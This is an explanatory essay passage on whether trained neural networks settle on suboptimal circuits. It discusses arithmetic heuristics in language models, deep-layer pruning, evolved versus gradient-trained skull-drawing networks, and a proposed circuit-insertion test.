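The three standards for judging the retina also apply to circuits. By the engineer's standard, almost any language model's arithmetic is poor, because a pocket calculator does better. The same-tissue standard compares the circuit only with what the same network could do with different weights. In a language model, this comparison has to include the effects on the rest of the model, since a better adding circuit might use neurons that other tasks require. The reachable standard considers only weights that ordinary training could reach from an ordinary random start.

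Lan and colleagues' trained network fails the same-tissue standard on accuracy because the hand-built network has the same design and is more accurate. It may still pass the reachable standard, since none of the 3,360 runs reached the perfect solution.

A researcher can build an alternative circuit by hand, or with software that translates a short program into weights. This shows that the network can hold the circuit, but not that training could produce it. Finding a better circuit in another training run shows both. For example, the copies of BERT that used sentence structure had a better circuit than the copies from other runs that matched words.

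Pruning a network, or training a smaller one to copy it (distillation), can show that the original is larger than its task requires. A known algorithm, such as adding digits and carrying, is only a starting point, because someone still has to show that the network could run it.

Any better alternative is enough to show that a circuit is worse than it could be, even if that alternative isn't the best possible. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, built a network by hand that perfectly predicted the symbols in nested sums such as ((1+1)+1). It took 967 bits to describe. An evolutionary search that rewarded short descriptions found a 431-bit network that predicted the test strings equally well. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already used description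 length to find networks small enough that some could be proved correct for every input.

### Sums by rule of thumb

Language models seem to do arithmetic untidily. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", focusing mainly on Llama3-8B. They ablated the components one at a time, replacing each one's activity with its activity on a different problem. A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feedforward blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these blocks, or 1.5 per cent, are enough to do this.

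Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a property of one input, such as whether it is even. Several rules together raise the score of the right answer, and no single rule determines it. Of the most important neurons, 91 per cent matched at least one rule. Ablating all the neurons for a rule reduced accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. The model still got many of these problems right because of the other rules.

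Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses approximate rules. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced its circuits in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) cite the model's method for adding 36 and 59, which relied partly on the rule that about 40 plus about 50 is about 92. A rough total can be enough if another part of the model supplies the last digit, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

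Llama3-8B's method is less accurate than carrying, since it gets some sums wrong. Nikankin and colleagues found that slightly more neurons applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer a little less support. This contradicted their initial suspicion that too few rules covered the sums it got wrong.

Transformers can learn to add more systematically than Llama3-8B does. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) found that a one-layer model trained on addition handled the digits in parallel streams. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) fully verified a transformer that adds whole numbers. But neither model's method is yet a workable alternative for Llama3-8B, which reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token. To carry from one digit to the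 next, Llama3-8B would first have to work out each number's digits, without harming its other abilities.

The training history shows little sign that the rules replaced a better method or are left over from an older one. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which it was good at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. At every checkpoint, ablating 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. Neurons that kept their rules to the end accounted, on average, for 79 per cent of the rules' contribution at each checkpoint. The others gradually lost importance, so some of them may be small vestiges.

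Learning these rules early could still have kept the model from developing a better method. Nikankin and colleagues raise this possibility, but the way models split numbers into tokens and the rarity of sums in ordinary text are at least as plausible explanations. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and carrying would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.5. The average loss would fall by only 0.000005, so training would do little to favor carrying. Training the same model with one token per digit, and then with far more sums, would help distinguish these explanations from the effect of learning the rules early.

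### Layers that a model can lose

Many language models still answer factual questions well after losing a large share of their layers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested models with 2.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their reasoning starts from the fact that each layer adds to a running total:

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f_\ell\big(x^{(\ell)}\big).$$

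Here $x^{(0)}$ is the list of numbers that enters the first layer, $f_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ adds, and $x^{(L)}$ is the total after all $L$ layers. If a block of layers barely changes the direction of the total, the model may do almost as well without it. The team found the block that changed the direction least, removed it, and trained the model briefly to repair the damage. The best blocks to remove were usually deep in the model, but not at the very end.

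Removing layers from language models barely changed their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, until it fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came after 45 to 55 per cent of the layers were gone in Llama-2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in Qwen models.

Pruning did more damage on other measures. After the repair, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly but steadily with each layer removed, and any pruning reduced scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The deep layers are therefore unnecessary for many factual questions, but they help the model predict text, which is what it was trained to do.

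The pruned model is smaller than the original but has a slightly higher loss, so whether it is better depends on how much one values size. To show that the deep layers are badly used, someone would need a model of the same size that uses them differently and has a lower loss. Gromov and colleagues suggest that training may not make proper use of these layers, but one would expect the same results if the shallow layers store most of the knowledge.

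*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that when researchers removed a quarter of a model's layers and then retrained it, it did about equally well whichever layers they removed, even if they chose at random. When they removed half the layers, the choice mattered a great deal. Models kept 42.2 per cent of their normalised score when the researchers chose layers by their effect on accuracy, 31.2 per cent when they chose by how little each layer changed the running total, and 20.5 per cent when they chose at random. Success after removing a few layers may therefore reflect how well the remaining layers can adapt more than what the missing layers did.

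Architecture could explain why deep layers change so little. Suppose each layer adds a vector of the same length, in a random direction, to a running total. The fifth layer would turn the total by about 27 degrees, but the 65th would turn it by only about 7. Real layers don't add vectors in random directions, but as the total grows, each deep layer's contribution would still be smaller relative to it.

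An accident during one training run is a less likely cause, because Gromov and colleagues saw much the same pattern in models that several companies had trained separately. A better test would be to train models that differ only in how they scale each layer's contribution, with several seeds for each. If changing the scaling made the deep layers harder to remove under every seed, the architecture would be responsible.

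### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues make an unusually close comparison between two networks of the same design that draw the same picture. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and a program mutated the small networks that had drawn them. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. One line of descent led to the network in this comparison, which draws a skull.

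The team rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture from random weights until its skull looked the same.

Because the inputs are pixels, one can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, the left and right sides of these pictures match from the early layers on, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides match only in the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it distorts the picture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast between two networks that draw a butterfly.

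Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate pieces do what one shared piece could do, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. Kumar and colleagues also looked at combinations of neurons, in case neat features appeared there but not in single neurons, and changed many weights at once. Both tests gave the same contrast.

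The two networks draw the skull equally well, so the trained one isn't suboptimal on the loss. The evolved network is better at producing sensible variations, which Kumar and colleagues expect to help with creativity, generalisation and further learning. Pictures of altered skulls don't test most of those expected benefits. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a more direct measure, which is how much a network forgets when it learns something new.

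Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning is a major cause. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between iterations 20 and 36, long before any of them looked like a skull, so later features built on that symmetry. The trained network learned the finished picture directly. This explanation relies on the networks' histories, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

One difference is the objective. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran the same kind of evolutionary program with a Picbreeder image as a fixed target. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, so aiming at a fixed target may matter more than using gradient descent. Picbreeder's visitors may also have unknowingly favoured weights that tolerate mutation. A network whose picture is ruined by any mutation has few attractive offspring, whereas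 gradient descent never tests what a network's offspring would look like.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with AI models that can interpret images and had them choose the parents. Changing the weights of one resulting skull network altered the picture fairly smoothly, and most of the results still looked like skulls. But the weights didn't control separate features such as the mouth. Human taste therefore seems unnecessary for part of the effect, though the evidence comes from only one skull network.

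Architecture matters too. The evolved network's wiring developed along with its weights, and gradient descent couldn't reproduce the skull on that wiring. It succeeded only on the layered version, which has many more connections. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find solutions built from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. If that is right, gradient descent doesn't always produce a disordered network, even with a fixed target.

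The training data are also limited to one skull, so the network gains nothing by learning that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on two, four or eight skulls to see whether a shared structure appears, but think more examples might just produce more fragments.

Their evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed in all three when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. The failures suggest that GPT-3 did not always add in the same way, but they can't show why, and GPT-4's success doesn't show whether it uses a single method.

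### Putting the better circuit in

In all three cases, factors other than history could also explain the circuit. The most direct way to isolate the effect of history is to give the network the better circuit, resume ordinary training, and see what happens.

1. Write the new circuit's weights into a copy of the trained network in place of the old circuit.
2. Hold the new circuit fixed and train the rest briefly, so that components used to the old one can adjust. Give an unaltered copy the same amount of training.
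3. Let all the weights change again, and continue training both copies with the original data, objective and learning rate.
4. Check whether the new circuit still does the job, and compare the two copies' losses.

| New circuit | Loss compared with the unaltered copy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | Lower | Training had kept the old circuit because it hadn't reached the better one |
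| Stays | About the same | Either circuit will do, so which one forms may be contingent |
| Stays | Higher | The new circuit is worse but now hard to remove |
| Disappears | The same or higher | The old circuit probably suited the full objective better |

The test can mislead if the learning rate is so low that any circuit stays, or so high that training destroys a good one. Inserting a deliberately bad circuit into a third copy would help, because if training can't remove that one either, a circuit's survival is little evidence that it is good. The loss also has to include any penalty on large weights, since training minimizes that too. Even a circuit that stays and lowers the loss may be one that training could never have reached, so it also helps to know whether training from other seeds produces it.

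For the skull, we can predict much of the result. The evolved network draws its own picture perfectly, so its loss is zero and plain gradient descent would not change it. The trained network's loss is also close to zero, so the loss barely favors either structure, and which one a network has depends on how it was produced. With weight decay, the evolved network might keep its picture but lose its tidy structure, which would be worth testing.

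Abudy and colleagues ran a test close to the insertion test, but on whole networks instead of single circuits. They used small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and keep a memory, and set their starting weights to values that solved a task perfectly or almost perfectly. They then trained the networks for 1,000 passes through the data. Some runs had no penalty on the weights, while others penalised their absolute size (L1) or their squares (L2). The table shows how far the loss on test strings was above the best possible value.

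| Task | At the start | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Matching brackets | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every network got worse on the test strings. Without a weight penalty, the loss on the training strings fell slightly in all three tasks as the networks began to fit chance patterns in those strings. With a penalty, training could also lower the sum of the loss and the penalty by shrinking the weights, even when this made the predictions worse.

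History can't explain the drift, because these networks started at the better solution and left it. In a separate experiment, Abudy and colleagues again started from the perfect networks, but used an evolutionary search that changed only the weights, and varied the objective. When the objective rewarded short descriptions, the test loss stayed within 1 per cent of the best possible value in all six tasks. With the L2 penalty, the loss ended up as much as 39 per cent above that value. The search method and starting weights were the same, so the difference came from the objective.

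The gradient descent results are weaker evidence of where training would have ended. Most of the changes without a penalty were tiny, and the team used only one seed and one penalty strength. Adam, the optimizer they used, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each update. At their rate of 0.0001, 1,000 updates could move a weight by only about 0.1, so if each pass was a single update, the networks may not have had time to settle.

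Language models should be less likely to fit chance patterns in their data, because they are usually trained on each piece of text only a few times. A better circuit might therefore last longer in a language model than in these small networks. But the new circuit would also have to work with components that had adapted to the old one, a problem that Abudy and colleagues avoided by starting with a complete solution.

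Parts of the test are already possible in transformers. Singh and colleagues moved layers between small transformers to study in-context learning, and Quirke, Neo and Barez propose reusing circuits that have already been verified. Modular addition would be a good place to try the whole test, because researchers know both the clock and pizza algorithms in detail and the networks take little compute to train. Researchers could insert a clock circuit into a pizza network whose attention is strong enough to run it, and a pizza circuit into a clock network. If each inserted circuit persisted at the same loss, which one a network learns would be contingent in that setting. If both networks ended up using the clock, training had probably just not reached it in the pizza network.
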